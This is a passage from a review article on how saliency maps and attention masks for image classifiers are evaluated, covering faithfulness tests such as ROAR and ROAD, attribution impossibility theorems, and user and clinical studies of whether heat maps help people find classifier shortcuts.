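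They then tested 18 methods and variants on ImageNet, Food 101 (photographs of dishes) and Birdsnap (bird species), removing 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels and training five networks for each combination. As controls they used a random ranking and an edge detector, neither of which depends on the classifier. With 90% of the pixels removed, the new networks had these accuracies, where lower is better for the map:

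| Ranking of the pixels | ImageNet | Food 101 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 76.7% | 84.5% |
| Random | 63.5% | 68.4% |
| Edge detector | 65.9% | 69.6% |
| Plain gradient | 66.8% | 78.4% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.2% | 80.9% |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.4% | 75.7% |
| Squared SmoothGrad | 11.1% | 8.3% |
| VarGrad | 10.4% | 15.7% |

The three basic methods did worse than random guessing. Ordinary SmoothGrad did worse still on Food 101, where the new networks reached 83.1% accuracy, almost as high as with nothing removed. Like SmoothGrad, the two successful methods add noise to the image and compute many gradient maps, but one squares the maps before averaging them and the other takes their variance.

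The basic methods did poorly partly because of how the test handles negative scores. Pixels with strongly negative scores rank last, so the test leaves them in the picture. When Hooker's group squared the scores before ranking them, the basic methods did better than random, but only slightly. These maps are therefore worse than a random guess only when the ranking counts negative scores as unimportant.

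The group didn't test Grad-CAM. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) ran ROAR on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs, and found that Grad-CAM and the paper's own pruning methods did significantly better than the other methods tested.

### What the retrained network can still learn

ROAR evaluates a different network from the one the map is supposed to explain. Suppose a classifier recognises huskies only by the snow, and a faithful map marks the snow. A new network trained on images without the snow may learn to recognise huskies equally well by their ears. Its accuracy doesn't fall, so the faithful map gets a bad score. Zhou and Booth's group raise this objection. Hooker's group had acknowledged that redundant features could make a good map score badly, but expected accuracy to drop sharply once all of them were removed.

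The new network can also learn from the shape of the holes. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, give the example of a classifier that says whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good map marks the object, and ROAR removes it, but the hole is where the object was, so the new network can still give the correct answer every time. They also trained a network on CIFAR-10 using only the masks, with no pixels from the photographs. It reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images.

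To make the holes hard to see, they replace each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours and add a little noise. Each direct neighbour has a weight of 1/6 and each diagonal one 1/12. If the direct neighbours have a brightness of 0.6 and the diagonal ones 0.3, the new pixel is $4 \times 0.6/6 + 4 \times 0.3/12 = 0.5$ before noise is added. Where neighbouring pixels are missing too, a computer solves the equations for all the missing pixels together.

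When the holes were filled with a constant colour, ranking eight methods by removing the most important pixels first gave an order unrelated to the one from removing the least important first, with a correlation of −0.01. The new filling raised this to 0.61. It also made retraining almost unnecessary, because the rankings with and without it now correlated at 0.84 and 0.94 for the two orders of removal. The group therefore dropped the retraining and called the result ROAD (remove and debias). Evaluating one method took 33 seconds instead of 65 minutes.

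Changing the filling also changed which method ranked best. Among four versions of integrated gradients, the one with ordinary SmoothGrad was the worst when the most important pixels were replaced first with a constant colour. With the new filling it was the best, and squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad, the winners in Hooker's experiments, came third and fourth. This study used smaller images and a smaller network than Hooker's, so the two don't directly contradict each other, but a reader choosing a method would get opposite advice from them.

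Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found a further problem that ROAD doesn't solve. Slightly blurring a finished map can't add information about the classifier, because blurring uses only the map. Yet it improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the average ROAD score in 78 of 81.

Both tests evidently give better scores to maps that remove pixels in solid blocks. Song and colleagues showed this with two kinds of random removal on bird photographs, neither of which depends on the classifier. When they removed half the pixels one by one, newly trained networks still reached 71% accuracy. When they removed a single random rectangle of the same area, accuracy was 28%. This effect may help explain why squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad did well, since Hooker's group had noticed that both seemed to remove whole objects. Song and colleagues don't want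 people to abandon ROAR, but advise them to report each map's blurriness alongside its score.

### A breast MRI study with four ways to remove a patch

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen examined how much such choices matter for a medical classifier in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (September 2026). They used 1,022 MRI scans, each of one breast, labelled "no lesion", "benign" or "malignant". The classifier was a vision transformer that processes a scan slice by slice and then combines the slices. It labelled 57% of the 116 test scans correctly and was best at recognising malignant ones.

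The group compared seven methods. Grad-CAM and HiResCAM use gradients. Last-layer attention and attention rollout use the transformer's attention weights, and Grad-SAM, gradient attention rollout and GMAR combine the two. The deletion test removed patches in four ways. The first three painted them black, white or in the darkest shade found in that scan, with the black and white lying far outside the range of any test image. The fourth blocked the patches inside the transformer, so that no other patch could draw information from them. The deletion areas for four of the methods, where lower is better, were:

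| Order of removal | Black | Darkest shade in the scan | White | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

All four methods clearly beat a random order with blocked patches, but with black patches they look about as good as a random order, and HiResCAM looks slightly worse. A researcher who had tried only black patches would have concluded that none of the maps reflected the classifier. In the figures, the methods look random only with black patches, although Poolpol and colleagues write that this happens with fixed-intensity replacement in general. With white patches, which also have a fixed intensity, Grad-CAM does much better than the random order.

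Which method scored better also depended on the curve. Grad-CAM had the better insertion score, 0.637 against 0.621 for gradient attention rollout. Gradient attention rollout had the better deletion score, 0.110 against 0.117, measured over only the first 30% of removed patches. The confidence intervals overlap in both cases, so the study doesn't establish which method is better.

Removing the class information had a much larger effect. Last-layer attention and attention rollout produce one map per image, whatever the class, while Grad-CAM produces one for each class. To compare them on equal terms, the group averaged each gradient method's maps over the three classes, using absolute gradients. Grad-CAM's deletion area rose from 0.336 to 0.475, moving it from joint first place to last, not far from the random order's 0.512. Attention rollout scored 0.413. The group suggest that part of the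 gradient methods' advantage comes from targeting a specific class rather than from how they compute importance.

But a doctor who wants to know why the network answered "malignant" needs a map for that class, so this information is a legitimate advantage. The averaged version of Grad-CAM is also a new method that nobody uses in practice, and the group don't claim it's the best way to remove the class. GMAR's results are harder to interpret because the paper gives two deletion areas, 0.412 and 0.445, for what appears to be the same test.

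Little of this was visible in the pictures. For one malignant scan, all the class-specific maps highlighted the lesion, although their scores differed widely. The results come from a single network that is often wrong, and the ranking may differ for a more accurate one.

### Planting the answer

Researchers can avoid the problem of filling holes by building a dataset in which they know what the classifier must use. *AttributionLab* (2023) does this with fully synthetic data, which guarantees a valid reference answer but, according to the paper itself, may seem primitive compared with real images. In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang (2019) trained models so that a feature should matter more in one than in another, and compared their maps. Some methods were more likely than others to mark features that shouldn't have mattered.

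Researchers can design a dataset so that a correct map should mark a chosen feature, but it is easy to choose a feature that the network can ignore. Zhou and Booth's group examined an earlier dataset in which dogs and birds always appeared on different backgrounds, so a correct map was supposed to mark the background. They found that a network could reach high accuracy using either the background or the animals alone, so a map that marked the animals might have been right.

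They closed this loophole by taking photographs of two similar bird species and giving each one of two labels at random, so the species no longer predicted the label. They then altered only the images with one of the labels, for example by adding a watermark, blurring a region or shifting its colours. A network that labels new images almost perfectly must be using the alteration, since nothing else predicts the label.

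The group trained 100 networks in this way, and 70% of them exceeded 95% accuracy. For these networks they measured what share of each map's total importance, ignoring signs, fell in the altered region. That share should have been close to 100%, but none of the five methods tested (the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) reached this consistently. SHAP, which estimates a region's average effect over the different orders in which regions could appear, did best with 69%. The altered regions covered 40% of the image on average, so a map that was the same everywhere would have scored 40%.

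The region counted as correct has to include places where an alteration could have been. If one class has a watermark at the top and the other at the bottom, a network can recognise the second class by the absence of a watermark at the top, so a map that marks the empty top edge is correct. Tests of this kind show that a method can miss a cue that is certainly there, but not how often it misses the subtler cues in ordinary photographs, which may be easier or harder to find than a watermark.

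### A theorem about what the scores can reveal

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that some saliency methods can't reliably show how the output would respond if a feature changed, though people often use them for this. The theorem applies to methods that are both complete and linear. Complete means that the scores add up to the change in output from the baseline. Linear here means that if the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each pixel, each pixel gets the score it would get on its own. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

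The theorem also assumes that the feature can vary around its present value, and that the baseline lies at least partly outside the range of changes the user is asking about. Finally, the family of possible models must be rich enough to behave in any way the user wants to test near the image and to follow a few straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks with ReLUs meet this last condition at moderate sizes.

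A single pixel is enough to see the problem. Suppose its brightness is 1 and the baseline is 0. Completeness then forces its score to equal the output at 1 minus the output at 0. Here are three networks whose outputs follow straight lines between the listed points:

| | Output at 0 | At 0.8 | At 1 | At 1.2 | Score | Gradient at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1 |
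| Network B | 0 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Network C | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Slightly brightening the pixel raises the output of A, lowers that of B and has no effect on C, yet the pixel's score is 0.5 in all three. The score can also change when the network's behaviour near the image stays the same. If network A's output at 0 were 0.5, for example, the score would drop to 0. The plain gradient distinguishes the three networks because it doesn't depend on a distant baseline.

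The theorem generalises this example to any image, any feature and any two behaviours near the image, such as rising and falling. Someone who sees only the feature's score and must decide between the two behaviours can't be sure of doing better than guessing. In statistical terms,

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

If a rule for interpreting the map correctly identifies every rising network with a probability of at least 90%, then there is some falling network that it correctly identifies with a probability of at most 10%. Averaging over several baselines doesn't help, because the theorem also applies to distributions of baselines.

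This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show that a map of a particular trained network is wrong, and training may favour networks whose scores are more informative. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of three sets of small images and tried to predict from the maps how changing a single pixel would affect the output. Predictions from integrated gradients and SHAP were close to random guessing, as were those from three methods the theorem doesn't cover: the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME. On tabular data, the last three sometimes did much better than chance. Single pixels are a severe test for images, since most people look at whole regions of a heat map, but the theorem also extends to groups of features.

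*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that the theorem is unsurprising because a simple list of scores obviously can't capture a very complex model. It proves that such lists fail even for very simple functions when several features are correlated, but that scores for groups of features can succeed. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when features are strongly correlated, as neighbouring pixels in a photograph are, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once.

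The theorem of Bilodeau's group leaves open any method that isn't both complete and linear, though being outside its scope doesn't make a method reliable. The gradient is reliable for sufficiently small changes, and all the usual methods describe a linear model correctly. It is also always possible to ask the classifier directly, by changing the feature many times and recording the output. Suppose the output can't change faster than a pixel's brightness, and the user wants to know whether changes of up to 0.05 in one pixel can move the output by 0.01. The group's formula for the chance of detecting such an effect with $n$ random trials gives

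$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2 \times 0.01}{0.05}\right)^n = 1 - 0.6^n$$

or 92% with five trials. With ten pixels, such as those of a small watermark, the same question takes about 20,000 trials, because the number grows exponentially with the number of pixels. That is several times the cost of a RISE map, and it answers only one question about one small region, but it comes with a guarantee that no heat map offers.

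## Do saliency maps help people find a classifier's mistakes?

A saliency map can help an engineer find a fault even if it fails a test of faithfulness, and a faithful map isn't much use unless people learn something from it. The best evidence that maps are useful comes from cases where researchers used them to find shortcuts that classifiers had learned. Controlled studies of ordinary users are less encouraging. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of 68 user studies, found some benefits but more often no effect, and in some studies people did worse with the maps.

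### Snow, a source tag and X-ray markers

For an experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues, who invented LIME, deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow. All the wolves in its 20 training photographs had snow behind them, and none of the huskies did. On another 60 photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

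Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning saw ten of the classifier's predictions. Eight were correct, and the two mistakes were on a wolf without snow and a husky in snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's maps and answered again. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned the snow or the background rose from 12 to 25.

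The researchers had planted this shortcut, so they did not need to confirm it. But every student saw the photographs first without the maps and then with them, and there was no control group, so some of the change may have come from looking at the photographs a second time. The classifier's two mistakes also strongly suggested that it was relying on the snow, and 12 students had noticed the snow before they saw any map.

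The horse classifier is a stronger case because its shortcut surprised the researchers. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examined two classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs in 20 categories. One was a deep network and the other an older design based on Fisher vectors, which summarise local features of an image. Both recognised horses very accurately. Maps made with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) marked the horse and rider for the deep network, but for the older classifier they were brightest over a tag in the lower left corner that named the photograph's source.

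The group searched the collection and found such tags on about a fifth of the horse photographs. Cutting the tag out of the pictures greatly weakened the older classifier's "horse" answer but left the deep network's almost unchanged. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the older classifier's answer from "car" to "horse". The researchers found the tag with the map and confirmed with these edits that it caused the older classifier's answer.

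Lapuschkin and colleagues inspected maps for all 20 categories by eye but missed a second shortcut. Their deep network needed square images, so they padded the photographs at the edges, and for aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue. The network had learned to use this padding to recognise aeroplanes. The researchers found the shortcut only after a program had grouped similar maps, and they confirmed it by changing the padding, which strongly affected the network's output.

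In the best-known medical example, *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained networks the way several published COVID-19 detectors had been trained. The 408 X-rays of patients with COVID-19 came from scientific figures and websites, and the 112,120 X-rays of patients without it came from a single American hospital. Any consistent difference between the sources therefore predicted the diagnosis.

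The networks lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals in Spain, which already suggested a problem. To find out what the networks had learned, the group made saliency maps with expected gradients, using X-rays of patients without COVID-19 as the baselines. Some maps marked the lungs, but many also marked the image corners, the shoulders, or the printed letters that distinguish a patient's left side from the right.

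DeGrave and colleagues tested the letters by swapping them between an X-ray with COVID-19 and one without. This divided the predicted odds of COVID-19 by about 280 in the first image and multiplied them by about a million in the second. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None of these lowered the first prediction more than the letters did, and only four raised the second more. This test used only one pair of images, but a different method supported the result. The group trained a generative network to make X-rays without COVID-19 look like those with it, and the reverse, and the network often added or removed the same letters. It also changed the lungs, so the data contained some genuine signs of disease too.

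In the horse and COVID-19 cases, specialists made many maps, had time to investigate anything that looked odd, and could edit the images. Someone who has to approve or reject a finished classifier usually has fewer maps and less time.

### Shortcuts that the user doesn't suspect

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, studied that situation by planting a shortcut in the training set of a bird and dog classifier. They put every bird in front of sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The trained network could tell sky from bamboo with 97% accuracy in pictures without animals, so it had learned the backgrounds.

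Most saliency methods revealed that the classifier relied on the background. The group used the structural similarity index (SSIM) to compare 15 kinds of map with an ideal map that marked only the background. Thirteen scored between 0.44 and 0.70. Squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad scored below 0.08, although they did well against a looser standard based on each method's own map of the empty background.

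The group then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The testers saw photographs of dogs with the predicted breeds and one kind of saliency map. They rated whether they would recommend the classifier for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). With plain gradient or SmoothGrad maps, the median rating was 4 for a sound classifier and 2 for one that relied on backgrounds. With integrated gradients, it was 3 for both. Most testers said the faulty classifier's maps didn't highlight what they expected, but some recommended it anyway.

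Participants rejected other faulty classifiers more firmly, such as one trained on wrong labels, and most said this was because the predicted breeds were wrong. Checking predictions is a sensible way to judge a classifier, but it doesn't reveal a shortcut, because a classifier with a shortcut gives the right answers as long as the cue is there. Adebayo and colleagues note that people might rely less on the predictions when they can't judge the answers themselves.

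In a follow-up, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether maps help someone who doesn't know which shortcut to look for. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class. They counted a network as relying on the cue only if adding it to images from other classes made the network assign more than 85% of them to the class trained with the cue, and as not relying on it only if the figure was below 10%.

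On hand X-rays with the tag, the gradient maps of networks that relied on it had a structural similarity (SSIM) of 0.65 with an ideal map that marked only the tag. The maps of networks that ignored the tag still scored 0.56. For guided backpropagation, the scores were 0.81 and 0.61. A bright tag is therefore only weak evidence that the network uses it, and an engineer who treated every bright tag as a shortcut would raise many false alarms.

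The group also compared the maps of the two kinds of network on X-rays without the tag, which might be the only ones an engineer sees. The maps were very similar with guided backpropagation (an SSIM of 0.75) and weakly similar, on the group's own scale, with the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients (0.35 to 0.39). The group concludes that none of the methods would alert the engineer.

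The low scores don't contradict this, because maps can differ without revealing a fault. Ye and Farnia's two copies of ResNet50 had even less similar gradient maps, though neither had a planted shortcut. An engineer also usually has no fault-free copy to compare with, and a map can't mark a tag that isn't in the picture. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion. It proposes another way to compare explanation methods and argues that some may be able to detect unknown shortcuts.

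None of the saliency methods revealed that a network relied on blurred backgrounds, even when the researchers knew what to look for. Unlike a tag, blur is spread over a whole area, so when a map highlights the background, the viewer can't tell whether the network responded to the blur or to something in the scene. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* checks the dataset directly by training a separate classifier to look for one suspected cue at a time. If this classifier can tell the X-rays of COVID-19 patients from the rest, the dataset contains that shortcut. The paper found that image sharpness and contrast revealed the diagnosis in COVIDx, an early public collection, but not in three collections that medical professionals had put together.

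The 2022 experiment also included 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. They rated dog-breed classifiers on the same scale from 1 to 5, and the researchers warned half the groups about possible shortcuts. Some people saw only the predictions. Others also saw SmoothGrad maps, the training images that had influenced the prediction most, or the results of TCAV, which measures how much a class depends on a concept that the user supplies, such as "tag". These were the median ratings:

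| Explanation | Sound network, no warning | Sound network, warning | Network with shortcut, no warning | Network with shortcut, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Among people who had no warning, SmoothGrad lowered the median rating of the faulty network from 4 to 3, a statistically significant change. But 3 is the middle of the scale, so these people became unsure and didn't reject the network. Only those who had both a warning and TCAV rejected it, and TCAV works only if someone has already thought of the concept to test. Adebayo and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to confirm a suspicion about a visible cue, on images that contain the cue and for the class the cue predicts.

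### Predicting and checking the answers

Another way to test whether people understand a classifier is to ask them to predict its answers. Colin, Fel and colleagues did this with 1,150 online workers in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021). In each of three rounds, participants saw five images with the classifier's answers and, in most groups, saliency maps. They then predicted the classifier's answers for seven new images without maps, so they couldn't read the answers off the maps.

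The experiment covered three tasks. The first repeated the test with wolves and huskies, this time with a control group. The second used leaves from two plant families that people can't tell apart by shape. The third used photographs of kit foxes and red foxes, which ResNet50 often confuses, and half of the answers shown were wrong. These are the average shares of correct predictions over the three rounds:

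| Map shown while learning | Wolves and huskies | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 75% | 60% |
| Conspicuity map | 59% | 77% | 56% |
| Plain gradient | 66% | 85% | 60% |
| Integrated gradients | 71% | 83% | 59% |
| SmoothGrad | 74% | 85% | 56% |
| Grad-CAM | 82% | 83% | 54% |
| Occlusion | 75% | 83% | 55% |

Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad significantly improved predictions for wolves and huskies. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients did so for leaves. No method helped with the foxes. The conspicuity map, the older kind of saliency map, marks what stands out to a viewer and contains no information about the classifier. It didn't help with any of these images, so the benefit of the other maps can't come only from having something extra to look at.

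Low faithfulness didn't explain the failure, since methods that did better on the deletion test were no more useful to people, and may even have been slightly less so. Usefulness did correlate strongly with how different the highlighted regions looked in the two classes. Snow looks nothing like grass, so a viewer can work out the rule from the highlighted location alone. Two foxes' ears look much alike, and a viewer can't tell from a bright ear whether its width or its pointed tip mattered. Colin and colleagues therefore suspect that the maps fail because they show which region the network used but not which features of it, which is also Rudin's objection. The results fit this explanation, but three tasks are too few to prove it.

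In practice, people more often need to know whether a particular answer is right. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, showed 320 lay people photographs, each with ResNet-34's answer and confidence, and asked whether the answer was correct. Some also saw a Grad-CAM map or a learned mask that marked the regions supporting the answer. Others saw a heat map from a program that finds the most prominent object without using the classifier, or the three most similar training photographs from the predicted class.

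A third of the classifier's answers were correct, a third were ordinary mistakes, and the rest were mistakes that the researchers had caused by changing the image too faintly for people to notice. On everyday ImageNet photographs, people judged 72.4% of the answers correctly with the confidence score alone, 72.6% with Grad-CAM, 73.9% with the learned mask and 76.1% with similar photographs. On dog breeds, which were harder, they judged 61.7% correctly with the confidence score alone, 60.6% with Grad-CAM, 56.7% with the learned mask and 57.2% with similar photographs. The last two results were significantly worse than the result with the confidence score alone.

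The maps did better when the group left out the provoked mistakes and weighted the other photographs by how common they are in ImageNet. A simple rule that accepted every answer above a certain confidence was right 80.8% of the time. People with only the confidence score reached 84.8%, and people with heat maps reached up to 88.8%. However, people shown the heat map that didn't depend on the classifier also beat the rule by at least about 6 points. Much of the benefit may therefore come from drawing attention to the object, not from explaining the answer. For dog breeds, people did worse than the rule with or without heat maps, and did slightly better than it only when shown similar photographs.

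Nguyen and colleagues point out that a heat map often marks the main object whether the classifier's answer is right or wrong. If the classifier mislabels another bird as a lorikeet, a colourful parrot, a photograph of a real lorikeet can show the mistake at once. They also tested 11 machine-learning researchers. The five who used Grad-CAM were right 68.0% of the time and the six who used similar photographs 76.7%, but these groups are too small to establish which method helps more.

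Sunnie Kim and colleagues found a similar problem in *HIVE* (2022), a study with nearly 1,000 participants that tested Grad-CAM and ProtoPNet, among other methods. Explanations made people more inclined to believe the classifier even when it was wrong, and the explanations for right and wrong answers were too similar for people to reliably tell which answers were right. This was also true of ProtoPNet's comparisons with training images, which Rudin recommends as an alternative to saliency maps. *How explainable AI affects human performance* reports the same bias towards agreement across the studies it reviewed, as well as large differences within and between studies.

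### Clinicians and biased advice

A doctor can often check a classifier's answer against other information about the patient, which might make a suspicious map easier to act on. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial published in *JAMA* in 2023. They gave 457 hospital clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and asked them to estimate the likelihood of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Some clinicians saw only an AI model's predictions, and others also saw heat maps on the X-rays.

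Without AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were right 73.0% of the time. A sound model raised this by 2.9 percentage points without heat maps and by 4.4 with them. The clinicians also saw predictions from deliberately biased models, such as one that overdiagnosed pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. These predictions lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without heat maps and by 9.1 with them. The difference of about 2 points could easily be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. The trial doesn't rule out a modest benefit from heat maps, but they didn't prevent most of the drop in accuracy.

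A trial with brain scans had a more favourable result. In *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024) asked 125 radiologists, other doctors and medical trainees to look for bleeding in 50 head scans. Everyone read each scan three times in separate sessions, once without AI, once with an AI prediction, and once with a prediction and annotations on the scan. Ignoring correct advice did more harm than following wrong advice. The annotations made people less likely to ignore correct advice, and they helped most in difficult cases with bleeding.

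*The Lancet Digital Health* published the trial in 2026. *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) reports that the AI was right in 80% of cases and that correct advice with annotations multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 1.84. A reader who is right 80% of the time without help would then be right about 88% of the time. But the comparison is with no AI, so the increase combines the effects of the correct advice and the annotations.

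The trial may also show little about saliency maps. In their abstract, Gaube and colleagues call the explanations annotations, not saliency maps. An outline around a suspected bleed can help a doctor find it, even if the outline doesn't reflect what the classifier used. Even if the annotations were heat maps, the main benefit was that people accepted correct advice more often. That is valuable when the AI is usually right, but it isn't the same as noticing its mistakes.

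### Maps compared with radiologists' markings

A heat map meant to reassure a doctor that the classifier has found the disease should at least mark the right place. Adriel Saporta, Pranav Rajpurkar and colleagues tested seven saliency methods on chest X-rays with ten common conditions, including lung lesions and enlarged hearts. The maps consistently located the conditions less well than radiologists did, according to Applied Radiology's *Approach to Demystifying Black Box AI Needs More Work* (2022). Rajpurkar concluded that the maps weren't yet reliable enough to validate individual decisions.

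The result is a good reason not to use these maps to find disease. It is weaker evidence about their faithfulness, because a map that misses a lesion may correctly show that the classifier relied on something else, as the maps of the COVID-19 detectors did.

Agreement with experts and faithfulness to the classifier can favour different methods. Yesil Science's *AI Explanations for Cancer Diagnosis Face Trade-Offs* (2026) describes a study that compared four methods on small images of lymph-node tissue. Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, agreed best with 2,847 pathologists' annotations, while SHAP did best on a test of faithfulness that removes the highlighted regions. The study used only one collection of images.

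In *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?*, Jaheen (2026) tried to separate the possible causes by auditing mammograms, which are X-rays of the breast. Dense breast tissue can hide tumours because it looks white on a mammogram, as many tumours do. The audit covered 1,345 images with cancer from 751 patients, three kinds of convolutional network, and maps made with Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and occlusion. Grad-CAM's brightest point fell on or within 5 mm of the lesion in 58% of the images of non-dense breasts, but only 44% of the images of dense breasts.

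Larger lesions are easier to hit by accident, so Jaheen also compared each map with chance. Leaving out a small correction that keeps the result finite, the score is

$$\lambda = \log_2 \frac{E / |M|}{(1 - E) / |B \setminus M|}$$

Here $E$ is the lesion's share of the map's total importance, $|M|$ is the lesion's area and $|B \setminus M|$ is the area of the rest of the breast. A uniform map scores 0 for a lesion of any size. If a lesion covers 2% of the breast and gets 4% of the importance, each of its pixels gets about twice as much as a pixel elsewhere, and the score is about 1. Grad-CAM scored 0.86 lower in dense breasts, so the ratio of importance per pixel between lesion and background was 45% lower.

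A random point would have hit the lesion slightly more often in dense breasts, so chance hits don't explain the gap. Much of it arose because clusters of tiny calcium specks were more common in dense breasts, and the maps located them much less well than solid lumps. Adjusting for this and other differences between the cases shrank the gap to 0.15 for Grad-CAM and eliminated it for integrated gradients. For occlusion, the gap fell from 1.27 to 0.56 and was still statistically significant, but most of the remaining gap came from one of the three networks. When Jaheen let the adjustment differ between the methods, no significant gap remained.

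However, the adjustment may remove too much. Density can affect which cancers a radiologist finds, so some of the difference in cancer types may be an effect of density. A more cautious adjustment that did not account for lesion type still left a gap of 0.51 for Grad-CAM. Patients with dense breasts get less accurate maps whatever the cause.

The other controls tested whether the lower scores in dense breasts came from the image, the saliency method or the classifier. A simple conspicuity map, which marks small spots that stand out from their surroundings and uses no classifier, scored 0.44 lower in dense breasts, so lesions there are evidently harder to see. All three saliency methods had larger gaps than this before adjustment, but only the difference for occlusion remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Maps from networks with random weights had no such gap, so the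 gap depended on what the trained networks had learned.

Jaheen also measured directly how much the classifiers relied on each lesion, by filling it in with the surrounding tissue and comparing the drop in the score with the drop from filling in other regions of the same shape. The classifiers relied less on lesions in dense breasts, where they were also less accurate. The score usually fell more when ROAD, the test that replaces pixels with values from their neighbours, removed the pixels the maps had marked than when it removed the least important ones. Some of the maps that missed the cancer therefore probably reflected accurately what the classifier used. The audit can't show what would happen in screening, because it used digitised films on which a radiologist had already found a lesion and so left out the cancers that dense tissue hides completely.

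## How does an attention mask show where a classifier looks?

An attention mask is a map of weights over image regions that a network computes and uses while it classifies. Changing the mask during this process would usually change the class scores. A saliency map is usually computed after classification, so it doesn't affect the result. Because attention weights are part of the calculation, they can be read directly from the network rather than estimated, although people dispute whether they explain the network's answer.

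Some convolutional networks have an added module that computes a mask. Vision transformers compute many masks for every image, because their tokens exchange information through attention.

### Masks in convolutional networks

An ordinary convolutional network condenses its feature maps into a single vector $g$ that describes the whole image, and computes the class scores from it. Jetley, Lord and colleagues (2018), in *Learn To Pay Attention*, replaced this vector with a weighted sum of features from an earlier layer. Their module takes the feature vector $\ell_i$ at each location $i$ and scores how well it matches $g$. A softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

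$$c_i = \ell_i \cdot g, \qquad a_i = \frac{\exp(c_i)}{\sum_j \exp(c_j)}, \qquad g_a = \sum_i a_i\, \ell_i$$

The weights $a_i$ are the mask. The last layer receives only $g_a$, so a location's features count towards the answer in proportion to its weight.

Suppose three locations have the features $(2, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0, 0)$, and $g$ is $(1, 0)$. The scores are 2, 0 and 0, and the weights are about 0.787, 0.107 and 0.107. The weighted sum is about $(1.57, 0.11)$, which comes almost entirely from the first location. A plain average would be about $(0.67, 0.33)$. The weights must add up to 1 even for a photograph of a blank wall, so its map may have a bright spot although no part of the wall is evidence for any class.

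The version with the best accuracy on small photographs instead computes the scores as $c_i = u \cdot (\ell_i + g)$, where $u$ is a vector the network learns in training. Because $u \cdot g$ is the same at every location, it cancels out in the softmax. The mask then depends only on how well each location matches $u$, and $u$ is the same for every image and class. Jetley and colleagues suggest that $u$ may represent a general concept of "objectness". In either version, each image has one mask per chosen layer, whatever class a user wants explained.

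Training adjusts the module together with the rest of the network, using only the image labels. The error rate on CIFAR-100, a set of tiny photographs in 100 classes, fell from 30.6% to 23.0% in a modified VGG network with masks at three depths. The modified network also had extra convolutional layers and shrank its feature maps later, so the masks may not account for the whole improvement. Adding masks to a ResNet slightly reduced accuracy, and the group suggest that its skip connections may already do a similar job. *Reproduction Report on "Learn to Pay Attention"* (2018) describes an independent implementation that replicated the classification results.

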